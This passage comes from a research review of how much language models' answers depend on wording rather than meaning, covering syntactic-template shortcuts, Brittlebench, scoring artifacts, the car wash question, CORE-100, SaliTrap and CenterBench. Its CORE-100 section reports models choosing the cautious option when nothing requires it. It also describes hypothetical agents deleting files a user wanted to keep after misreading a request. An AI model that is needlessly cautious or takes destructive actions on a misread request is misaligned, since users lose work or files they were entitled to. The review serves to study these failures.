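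The GPT models' scores do not match the profile of a template shortcut very well. Such a shortcut should produce high in-domain scores on antonyms and nonsense, but GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50 and 0.25 on these after a perfect score on synonyms, which is closer to the profile for a link with certain words. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 0.89 on in-domain nonsense and only 0.44 on synonyms, a pattern that fits none of the profiles. Even the models trained on the artificial data, which is known to contain the correlation, scored low on nonsense. The test may therefore miss the shortcut it is meant to detect, or label it as something else.

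The results for Meta's Llama-4-Maverick are ambiguous in another way. Its scores on E-SNLI barely depended on the template (0.84 and 0.81 for synonyms, 0.72 and 0.73 for paraphrases), which Shaib and colleagues interpret as memorisation. But a model that had learned the task would also have steady scores on sensible prompts. Scores on broken prompts should separate the two explanations, but Llama's were between 0.53 and 0.60, which is neither clearly high nor clearly low for a task with three possible labels.

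Mistakes are also hard to define when the prompt is broken. One antonym prompt for GPT-4o-mini gives a tweet and asks, "What is not the attitude of this bulletin? positive, negative, neutral". If the model answers "positive" for a positive tweet, it may have ignored the word "not", or it may have guessed from the list of labels that the user wanted an ordinary classification. In one published example, the model answered "neutral" for a tweet labelled positive, which correctly answers the question as worded but does not match the expected label.

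### Whether selection explains the gap

Labelling templates by the model's own successes creates a more serious problem, because it can produce a gap even if wording has no effect. The in-domain group will contain more of the easy items, since a model gets those right in most templates, and the hard items will mostly end up in the cross-domain group. A model will then do better in-domain on any new version of the questions because the in-domain questions are easier.

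A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Half of the tweets are easy and half are hard. The model labels easy tweets correctly with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.3, whatever the wording. There are five templates, and the model's successes are independent of each other. Once the tweets it labels correctly in all five are removed, its expected scores on the synonym version are 0.61 in-domain and 0.38 cross-domain. This gap is more than half the size of GPT-4o's, even though template and subject have no connection in the example.

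Ordinary prompt sensitivity would widen the gap further. If an awkward wording makes a model misread a tweet, a synonym version with the same structure could easily cause the same misreading, even if the model hasn't linked that structure with a subject. Shaib and colleagues report no control for either effect. They could compare the two groups of templates within each tweet, which would remove differences in difficulty between tweets but not prompt sensitivity. The training experiment doesn't have this problem because the experimenters decided in advance which template belonged to which relation.

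The test sets also seem to have been very small. GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all consistent with eight prompts, and its cross-domain scores with nine. If so, the fall from 1.00 to 0.44 is a fall from eight out of eight to four out of nine, and one different answer would change either score by more than 0.1. GPT-4o's scores are consistent with 16 and 14 prompts. These sizes are inferred from rounded figures, but results from so few prompts would be weak evidence even without the selection problem.

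Shaib and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because, of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on these datasets. They also did not test reasoning models, which might notice that a question makes no sense. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there appears to be no direct replication on models released in 2026.

### Related results on newer models

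The nearest result from another group concerns mathematics. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) took questions that models had answered incorrectly and rephrased them, without changing their meaning, using syntactic templates from questions that the models had answered correctly. The models often solved the rephrased questions. Across several datasets, models also failed more often on questions with more complex syntax. The paper measures complexity with Dependency Locality Theory, which holds that people find a sentence harder to process when related words are further apart.

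This supports the broader idea that models can fail at a problem because of its wording. It is weaker evidence for a link between sentence structure and subject matter, because the rephrased questions were also simpler. A long, tangled sentence may be hard for a model for the same reason it is hard for a person. There is also a selection effect, since the model might have answered some of the failed questions correctly after any rewording.

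*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested a much wider range of models, 23 in all, with between about 0.3 billion and 235 billion weights. Its syntactic changes include turning active sentences into passive ones and moving question words, while keeping the meaning the same. This tests claim (a) by measuring how much structure affects the answers, but it does not test whether a model has learned to associate certain structures with certain subject matter.

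### Varied syntax as a remedy

Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax in training data, especially within each domain. If facts about countries appear in many kinds of sentence, a model is less likely to depend on any one kind. But their definition implies that domains also need to share templates. If geography had 50 templates that no other domain used, each would still identify geography. A template stops being a clue to the domain only when it is about equally common in all of them.

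They did not test the remedy, which Zewe's article describes as something they may study later. Developers have tried related methods, though. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's software for generating training data, reports that the accuracy of early versions of the company's Nemotron models varied by as much as 15 percentage points between phrasings of the same question. The developers wrote 50 combinations of introductory wording and answer format, then used software to vary them in six ways, including sentence type, tone and the order of the prompt. Other models checked the quality of the results. In the training mixture for Nemotron 3 Nano, 75% of the prompts had varied wording and the rest had standard wording. NVIDIA reports that this roughly halved the variation between phrasings on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

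This is encouraging, but it is the company's own figure, and it concerns prompt sensitivity. The method varied the instructions around a problem but not the problem. A model could become much more consistent across different instructions and still associate a question's sentence structure with a subject.

Cohere, another AI developer, had a similar problem with a translation model. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that training with fixed instructions such as "Translate this to [Language]" caused the model to overfit to that wording. The developers replaced the fixed instructions with paraphrases written by people and thousands of automatically generated variants with different words and syntax, and translated these into every language the model supports. Their description of the change includes no measurement of how much it helped.

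*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) describes several research methods for making models robust to paraphrase, including CoIN, which trains a model on sets of instructions that mean the same thing, and PAFT, which varies the prompt during fine-tuning so that the model depends less on one wording. None of them is designed specifically to break a link between templates and domains.

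Varied wording can only remove shortcuts that depend on wording. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining data presented each person in 50 different text templates, and the models still learned to rely on surnames. The surname predicted the answer in every template, so varying the sentence around it did not weaken the correlation.

A small addition to the OLMo-2 experiment would test the remedy directly. One group of models would learn the facts with one template per relation, as before, and another would learn the same facts with templates shared by all 17 relations. The second group's sentences would have to name the relation, because a shared template would not indicate which fact to give. The first group's sentences should name it too, to keep the comparison fair. If varied syntax works, only the first group should do badly when a relation appears in an unfamiliar template.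 Shaib and colleagues trained their models on a single graphics processor, so cost should not be much of an obstacle.

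## Tests that change the wording and keep the meaning

To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers ask a model the same questions in several wordings and compare the results. Shaib and colleagues did this with their synonym and paraphrase versions, and other groups have done it on a much larger scale. Their estimates of how much wording changes the results range from almost nothing to very large. The studies use different models and different ways of deciding whether an answer is right, and the scoring method strongly affects the estimates.

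### Swings from formatting alone

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. A prompt laid out as "Passage: (text) || Answer: (text)" might get capitalised labels, a dash in place of the colon, or a line break in place of the bars. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and recorded the spread, the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst.

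The median spread in accuracy across prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points, and on one task the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, varied by 76 points. Larger models, instruction tuning and more worked examples in the prompt did not remove the effect. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so no single format gives a fair comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the 70-billion-weight version led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least two points in a different format.

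### Hard questions and unstable ones

The spread compares average scores, so it misses changes that cancel out. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, compare the answers question by question instead. The team worked mostly at Meta and included Shaib. They score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, then split the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within a question.

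The first part is large when a model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong, so it reflects how hard the questions are for that model. The second part is large when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

Suppose two models each answer three questions in three wordings, and each gets six of the nine answers right.

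| Question | Model A, wordings 1 to 3 | Model B, wordings 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, right | wrong, right, right |
| 2 | right, right, right | right, wrong, right |
| 3 | wrong, wrong, wrong | right, right, wrong |

The total variance is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 for both models. Model A averages 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions. The variance of those averages is also 2/9, so none of the variance is within questions and its brittleness score is 0%. Model B averages 2/3 on every question, so all of its variance is within questions and its brittleness score is 100%. Both models get two of the three questions right under every wording, so the spread would be zero for both.

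A brittleness score of 50% means that wording accounts for half of the variance in a model's correctness, not that half of its answers flip. A model with 80% accuracy has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. At a score of 50%, two randomly chosen wordings of a question will differ in correctness about 16% of the time.

### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues made 15 kinds of edit, in four groups. Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or drop small words such as "of". Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the text. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. For the fourth group, GPT-4o paraphrased the questions by changing the vocabulary, the syntax or any other part of the wording.

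An edit counts as preserving the meaning if the right answer stays the same and the text still contains what a reader needs to work out that answer. A judge model checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest edits and found five failures, some caused by breaking up phrases such as "greater than".

The main experiment used six multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 (both since superseded) and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for some of the models and edits, with no worked examples in the prompt.

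| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | New syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 45.3 |

Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text halved Llama 3.1 8B's score, and adding a persona lowered its score by 15 points. The same edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only two points and one point, respectively. Typos lowered every model's score by between four and nine points. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step helped very little, reducing its average loss on the three most damaging word-level edits from 2.8 points to 2.4.

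The paraphrases are the best test of claim (a), that the output changes when only the wording changes, and they usually affected the scores least, except with GPT-5. But they may have been too easy. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o could have standardised the language or produced text that other models handle well. The typo setting gives each word an even chance of being misspelled. People would probably make more mistakes on such text too, but the study has no human comparison.

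Across all the edits, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. It accounted for over half on two of the tests, MMLU and GPQA, while question difficulty accounted for more than wording on the other four. Wording's share depends on the edits chosen, and harsher edits would raise it.

They are also upper bounds, because each model answered each prompt only once, so the effect of wording can't be separated from run-to-run variation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on questions in seven equivalent wordings, repeating each wording five times. Whether an answer was correct changed more often between wordings than between repetitions of the same wording. When the models always chose the most probable token, repeated runs still differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Chance therefore probably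 explains some of the variance that Brittlebench attributes to wording, but not most of it.

In the most quoted result, a single edit changes the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models, and a change can be as small as two adjacent models swapping places. One such swap among six models gives a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The average correlation with the original ranking was about 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 after padding with line breaks. Rankings of models with similar scores are therefore fragile, but most edits left the broad order largely unchanged.

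### Restating failed mathematics problems

Most of Brittlebench's edits make a prompt messier. Williamson and colleagues did the opposite by simplifying the syntax of problems that models had failed. They tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on four sets of mathematics word problems. For each failed problem, software found the solved problem with the most similar grammatical structure. Llama 3 8B then rewrote the failed problem to match that structure, and the researchers retested the original model on the new version.

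The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column follows from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy at first | Accuracy with failures restated | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 38% | 46% | 13% |
| Granite 7B | 24% | 36% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 60% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 89% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 83% | 32% |

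On two of the other sets, SVAMP and ASDiv, rewording let the models solve between 19% and 27% of the problems they had failed. They could evidently already do the arithmetic in the ones they then solved, so a wrong answer to one wording is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

The gains are weaker evidence about the effect of syntax. Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the problems the model had failed, so accuracy could not fall, and they did not compare their rewrites with rewordings that kept the syntax complex. Some rewrites also removed distracting material. In one original problem, Rachel's parents want her to have fun on her birthday, find a circus in town and ask about prices at the ticket booth. In the rewrite, they take her to the circus and buy seven tickets at $44 each. An annotator judged that the meaning was unchanged in all ten pairs checked, but the sample was small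 and included only rewrites that the model had solved.

On GSM8K, the failed problems scored about three to five points higher on the paper's measure of syntactic complexity. However, this supposedly length-independent score adds two ratios to the raw number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, and that count probably makes up most of the total. A problem with more of these words is longer and may well need more steps, which would make it harder whatever its syntax.

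### How much of the change comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how researchers marked the answers. One common method, likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the available options and takes the highest as its choice, without having the model write an answer. A new layout can alter those probabilities even if the model would have written the same answer. Another method compares the written answer with a reference text. If the reference is "50 years", a typical word-matching score gives "Fifty years" only half credit.

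Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They compared the usual scoring with the verdicts of another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, likelihood scoring put the accuracy of Gemma 2 anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores that far apart could not have so small a standard deviation, so this is probably a misprint.)

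The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across templates. The average rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. On the MATH benchmark, where the usual software already recognises equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed.

Changing the scoring method had a similar effect on an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2. This casts doubt on the largest swings that Sclar and colleagues found, since they tested the same model family and mainly ranked answers by probability. They found even larger spreads when they checked how the written output began, but that method is also rigid.

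The human check in the same paper is less favourable to its conclusion. Three annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues consider this high, but the other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA the figure was 48%. Because people marked the answers without a rigid scoring rule, much of this instability must be real, though on MATH the templates also used different worked examples. Average accuracy hides such changes, as with Model B above. On the multiple-choice tests, the templates varied only the instructions and option labels, not the question, so the results do not rule out greater sensitivity to the wording of the question itself.

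Part of the objection still applies to Brittlebench. On the multiple-choice tests, the models write out their answers, which avoids likelihood scoring. But the scoring software accepts only a letter inside a particular answer tag, so a model that puts the right letter elsewhere presumably gets no credit. Romanou and colleagues do not report how often the tag was missing, and they did not re-score the answers with a judge.

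Some of their scores suggest that the software missed many answers. With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 11%. Most of the questions have four or five options, so guessing would score at least 20%. The model probably often failed to give an answer the software could read. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54% and Qwen 3 32B scored 65% even before any edits. Williamson and colleagues got 75% and 85% from much smaller and older members of the same families. The prompts differed, but the larger models are unlikely to be worse at school mathematics.

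A different problem arises in programming, where a model can copy broken words into its code. Word-level edits reduced Qwen 3 32B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 37% to 1% because the model made errors such as writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". The low score is correct because the code fails, but Romanou and colleagues point out that the intended logic was intact.

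The padding results are therefore the least trustworthy. The loss from typos is harder to attribute to scoring, since GPT-5 lost nine points from typos and less than one from quotation marks. Some individual answers are also ones that any judge would mark wrong. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a problem about four books on a shelf whose answer is 188 mm. When the problem's sentence structure was changed, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information.

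### What a changed answer leaves open

Phi-4's reply at least gives a clue to what went wrong. Most of these tests record only whether an answer was right, and a wrong answer could come from misreading the question, making an arithmetic mistake after reading it correctly, or leaving out a tag. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, though such a change might well mean the model read the question differently.

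The same difficulty arises with a request that has no single right answer. Suppose an agent deletes files when a user asks it to "clean up" a folder, but sorts them when she asks it to "tidy" the folder. The two wordings had different effects, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the agent took "clean up" to mean "delete", or understood both requests the same way and happened to carry them out differently.

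## Tests that keep the wording and change the meaning

A mistake is easier to interpret if the meaning of a request changes while most of its words stay the same. Suppose someone removes the wolf and the cabbage from the riddle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The answer is then to row the goat across. A model that still lists the seven crossings has evidently answered the original riddle. That would be an example of claim (b), that the output stays the same when the meaning changes. Shaib and colleagues tested this claim with antonyms, but some of their prompts did not really reverse the meaning.

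### Instructions to do a different task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) trained models on natural language inference using more than 30 prompt templates. Some templates described the task. Others described a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news, and others contained an irrelevant sentence. The models often learned equally fast with all of them. However, the models also had labelled examples, which showed them what to do regardless of the template.

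In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and models the same prompts, without examples. In one item, a passage explains that male rabbits are called bucks and females are called does. The instruction asks whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The right answer is yes, but someone who instead judges whether the passage implies the sentence will answer no.

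People generally followed the instruction. T0++ and Flan-T5, two models from 2022, tended to do inference anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its results varied a lot. For example, GPT-4 did inference every time it was asked whether two sentences had the same meaning.

People also treated the task as inference when the instruction was only an irrelevant remark about Middle English grammar. They gave the right inference answer 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4. An unchanged answer is therefore an error only if the new wording describes a different task.

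### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk, although he needed to take the car with him. The company Opper AI then tested the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials. The question looks like an ordinary one about a short trip, where walking is usually sensible.

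Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even a correct answer is ambiguous. A model might say "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it favours driving in general. These explanations would predict different answers only if the user were going there for an errand that doesn't need the car, such as buying a gift card.

They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenario pairs. The two versions of a scenario differ by a small edit that reverses the choice people prefer. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Each model answered each version seven times by choosing between two options. The table shows how often some of the models chose the cautious option, the one the hidden requirement makes necessary.

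| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually gave the cautious answer to both versions even though their meanings differed. Llama 4 Scout usually gave the same answer to both versions in 58 pairs, choosing the cautious option in 39 and the easy one in 19. This is probably the most direct measurement of claim (b) in fairly recent models, and the claim is true of the better ones in only a minority of cases. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios.

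Models still make the car wash error. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models together chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. The average model chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference for the car wash, since the car has to be there to be washed. But in every model, the preference for walking declined with distance along much the same curve for both destinations, and the car wash only shifted the curve towards driving. For the car wash, six of the models didn't switch to driving until the distance was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.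 The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

Telling a model to think step by step changed the difference between the two versions by about one point or less in the four models tested. Built-in reasoning stayed at its default setting, so this does not show what switching it on or off would do. Another prompt told the model to imagine that the most salient thing in the scenario was missing. DeepSeek R1 then chose the cautious option 31 points more often when nothing required it. Its score barely moved on the versions with a requirement, so a test using only those versions would have missed the harm.

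The same caution applies to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question alone. With a short reasoning framework as its prompt, the model answered "drive" in all 100 trials of a follow-up run. When the framework was part of a longer prompt of the kind used in products, the model answered "drive" in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and six of 20 with another. The model's answer was very sensitive to the prompt, but without a version of the question in which walking is right, the results can't show that the framework made the model consider the car.

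### Noticing the problem and carrying on

Extra details can also lead a model to mistake a problem for a familiar kind. GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes school mathematics problems and adds clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. Strictly speaking, it belongs with the rewording tests, since the right answer stays the same.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 impossible tasks that include irrelevant numbers. A user might plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it identifies the problem and does not give a plan or calculation that assumes the task is possible.

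Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 55% of the items, and GPT-5.5 passed 46%. Eight models passed fewer than 30%. Models did worse on items with more irrelevant numbers. These pass rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote items in which a strong model had spotted the flaw and selected versions that made it fail. Every item also has a flaw, so a model that treated every request as flawed would score well.

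GLM-5.1 mentioned the flaw but carried out the task anyway on 44% of items, and passed 27%. GPT-5.5 mentioned the flaw and went ahead on 22%. When Wu and colleagues asked such models about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models often knew it. In these cases, therefore, the model had read the request correctly and failed in what it did next. A detailed plan with a warning somewhere inside it is still better for the user than one with no warning.

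### Patterns set up in the conversation

A competing pattern can also come from the conversation itself. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told models, for example, to answer every question in the conversation with "USA". They inserted between one and 50 exchanges they had written themselves, in which the assistant answered "EU". They then asked a new question and checked whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern.

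Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models. With fixed phrases like "USA", the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with a mean of 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 50% or below after 16 contrary replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so after one. Scores on two standard benchmarks did not predict which models would keep following the instruction. They have no firm explanation for Llama's result, but it shows that a model can follow the instruction despite the pattern.

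Models did better, with a mean of 43%, when the instruction called for a full response, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. A follow-up with three models suggests that they improved because the earlier replies were varied. When the models had to classify each question with a single word, they did about as badly as with fixed phrases, even though they had to read the question to classify it. They did much better when the replies were varied sentences unrelated to the question. Tests with one repeated phrase may therefore exaggerate the problem for ordinary conversations.

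Two of the models could run with or without reasoning. The table shows how often they followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% or 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B, reasoning | 68% | 60% |

The paper gives both figures for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, in different places, but the improvement is large either way. With fixed phrases, Hermes fell to 50% after one contrary reply without reasoning and after 31 with it. Reasoning did not remove the effect, and Hermes sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested more than 20 models on two instruction-following benchmarks and found that step-by-step reasoning could significantly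 lower accuracy even where there is no such conflict.

Whether the model complied also depended on what it was told to say. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to say things like "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful" 87% of the time, but followed instructions to say the opposite only 6% of the time. It is reassuring that the model rarely made false statements when told to, but the gap means that testing one kind of instruction is a poor guide to how a model will respond to another.

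Following the pattern is an error here because the instruction covered every question, but it is an understandable one. A user who asked for "USA", received "EU" 50 times and never objected has given some evidence that she no longer minds. In Xie and colleagues' account of prompting, every contrary reply is more evidence about the task, and enough of them could outweigh even a clear instruction.

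### Predicting choices without the instructions

Earlier behaviour in the prompt also complicates a test of Centaur, a language model further trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The training data contained over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. Centaur predicted these choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task.

Liu and Ding (2025) suspected in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur did this without using the instructions. They altered the prompts in three ways for the four tasks on which it had done best.

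| What they changed | What Centaur still received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the instructions | The record of each round | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced them with a rule to always output "J" | The new rule and the record | 4 of 4 |
| Removed everything except the choices | The sequence of key presses | 2 of 4 |

They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues. The first row is weak evidence for this, because much of the task is clear from the record. In a gardening task, for example, the record describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points they got or missed.

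Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the false rule to output "J" every time, but Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, not to follow instructions. If the record showed a participant pressing other keys, the best prediction was that they would keep ignoring the rule.

The last row is harder to dismiss because the prompt contained only the key presses, which did not identify the task. Centaur must have used regularities in the sequence, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. Predicting human behaviour well is therefore not enough to show that a model understands the experiment. But on all four tasks, Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered prompts, so it had evidently learned to use the instructions too.

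*Not Even Wrong* (2025), another critique, argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. It also notes that Centaur's developers originally presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition, but softened that claim in the published version.

### When plausibility overrides sentence structure

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, found that models often don't do well when sentence structure alone determines the answer, although they should if they relied on syntax over semantics. Their benchmark, CenterBench, has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with clauses nested inside one another. An example with two nested clauses is "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". A reader has to match the nouns and verbs from the inside out: the boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the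 cat meowed.

Half of the sentences describe plausible events. The other half have the same structure but give each character somebody else's typical action, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The sentence's structure shows that the waiter delivered the mail, but a model that relies on what usually happens would pick the mailman.

The table shows the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in percent, on the simplest questions, which ask who did what.

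| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

With one nested clause, Claude could follow the sentence's structure even when the meaning was odd. With six, it got fewer than half of the implausible questions right but most of the plausible ones, probably in part by guessing from what dogs and cats usually do. With reasoning, it did nearly as well on the implausible questions as on the plausible ones. The other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also did worse on deeply nested implausible sentences.

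The effect is smaller over all the questions, which also include counting characters and tracing causes. With six nested clauses, the three models without reasoning had an average gap of just over nine points. Madhusudan and colleagues report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude. But averaged across all levels and question types, its advantage on plausible sentences works out at about eight points, so the median probably counts gaps in either direction as positive. On questions about the consequences of a character's involvement, models did slightly better with implausible sentences (20% against 15%).

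The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two sets of sentences use different words. An implausible sentence may have a skunk that "roared" or a bat that "trumpeted at" something, and unusual verbs could cause mistakes on their own. A reasoning trace from Gemini is more direct evidence. The model was asked about a bicycle in a sentence where the right verb was "orbited", and it chose "cycled around" because that made sense for a bicycle.

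### A familiar pattern against what the text says

In CenterBench, the models would have done better by relying more on syntax, so "syntax over semantics" does not describe model failures in general. A description that covers both kinds of failure is that a familiar pattern sometimes outweighs what the text says, whether the pattern is a sentence template, the usual advice about short trips, or what mailmen normally do. *Embers of Autoregression* reports a similar failure, in which GPT-4 replaced a correct but unlikely sentence with a more ordinary one. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work in which scrambling the labels on worked examples often made little difference, which suggests that models relied on the labels' usual meanings.

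"Outweighs" also seems more accurate than "replaces". In the walk-or-drive experiment, mentioning a car wash raised each model's odds of driving by a roughly constant factor across distances. Bayes' rule would give this result if the destination and the distance were independent pieces of evidence. In the least affected model, the factor was about seven, which was too small to overcome a strong preference for walking 50 or 100 metres. The models used the relevant information but gave it far too little weight, since the need for the car should have decided the answer.

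This description is too loose, because "familiar" can fit almost any mistake. "EU" isn't a common answer to factual questions in ordinary text, and the pattern was frequent only within the conversation. In CORE-100, models often chose the cautious option even for an object as easy to carry as a lamp. One could call caution familiar too, perhaps because training rewards it or because the car wash question had become famous. But if walking too readily and driving too readily both count as following a familiar pattern, the description can't be used to predict which one a model will do. To test it properly, researchers would have to know a pattern's strength first, as in Wang and colleagues' surname experiment, and then predict the errors.

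### Where people make similar mistakes

People also miss changes to a question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. As in the SaliTrap failures, the person has the relevant knowledge and would use it if asked directly. Moses also fits the theme of the question, much as a short distance fits a question about walking.

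The resemblance is weaker for plain instructions. Webson and colleagues found that people usually did the unexpected task when an instruction clearly described it, while most of the models tested did not. In CORE-100, people noticed nearly all the requirements, and only one of the ten models distinguished the two versions better than people did. CenterBench adds little to the comparison because its human test was small, with 24 volunteers, three people per sentence, and one sentence of each type at each of four levels of complexity. Accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% to 39% and then rose to 72% on the most complex ones, which is probably noise.

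How carefully people read also affects the comparison. People who fall for the Moses illusion are answering a trivia question quickly, whereas the CORE-100 raters were trained and were judging whether each action made sense. A model that does as well as a hurried reader may be good enough for casual questions. But someone who asks an agent to delete "the drafts I have now sent" needs it to read as carefully as the raters did, because if it misreads "now" as "not", it will delete the drafts she wants to keep.

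## Whether models notice that a request has more than one reading

A careful reader can tell "now sent" from "not sent", but some requests remain ambiguous even after careful reading. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) describe a database user who asks for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading needs a different query.

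A model could detect that the request has two readings, list them, choose the one the user probably meant, and tell her about the choice. Studies often merge these four abilities, although a model can have one without the others. For example, a model that always applies the budget to both genres may often choose correctly without detecting the ambiguity. A model can also detect the ambiguity and still run one query without comment, which is claim (c).

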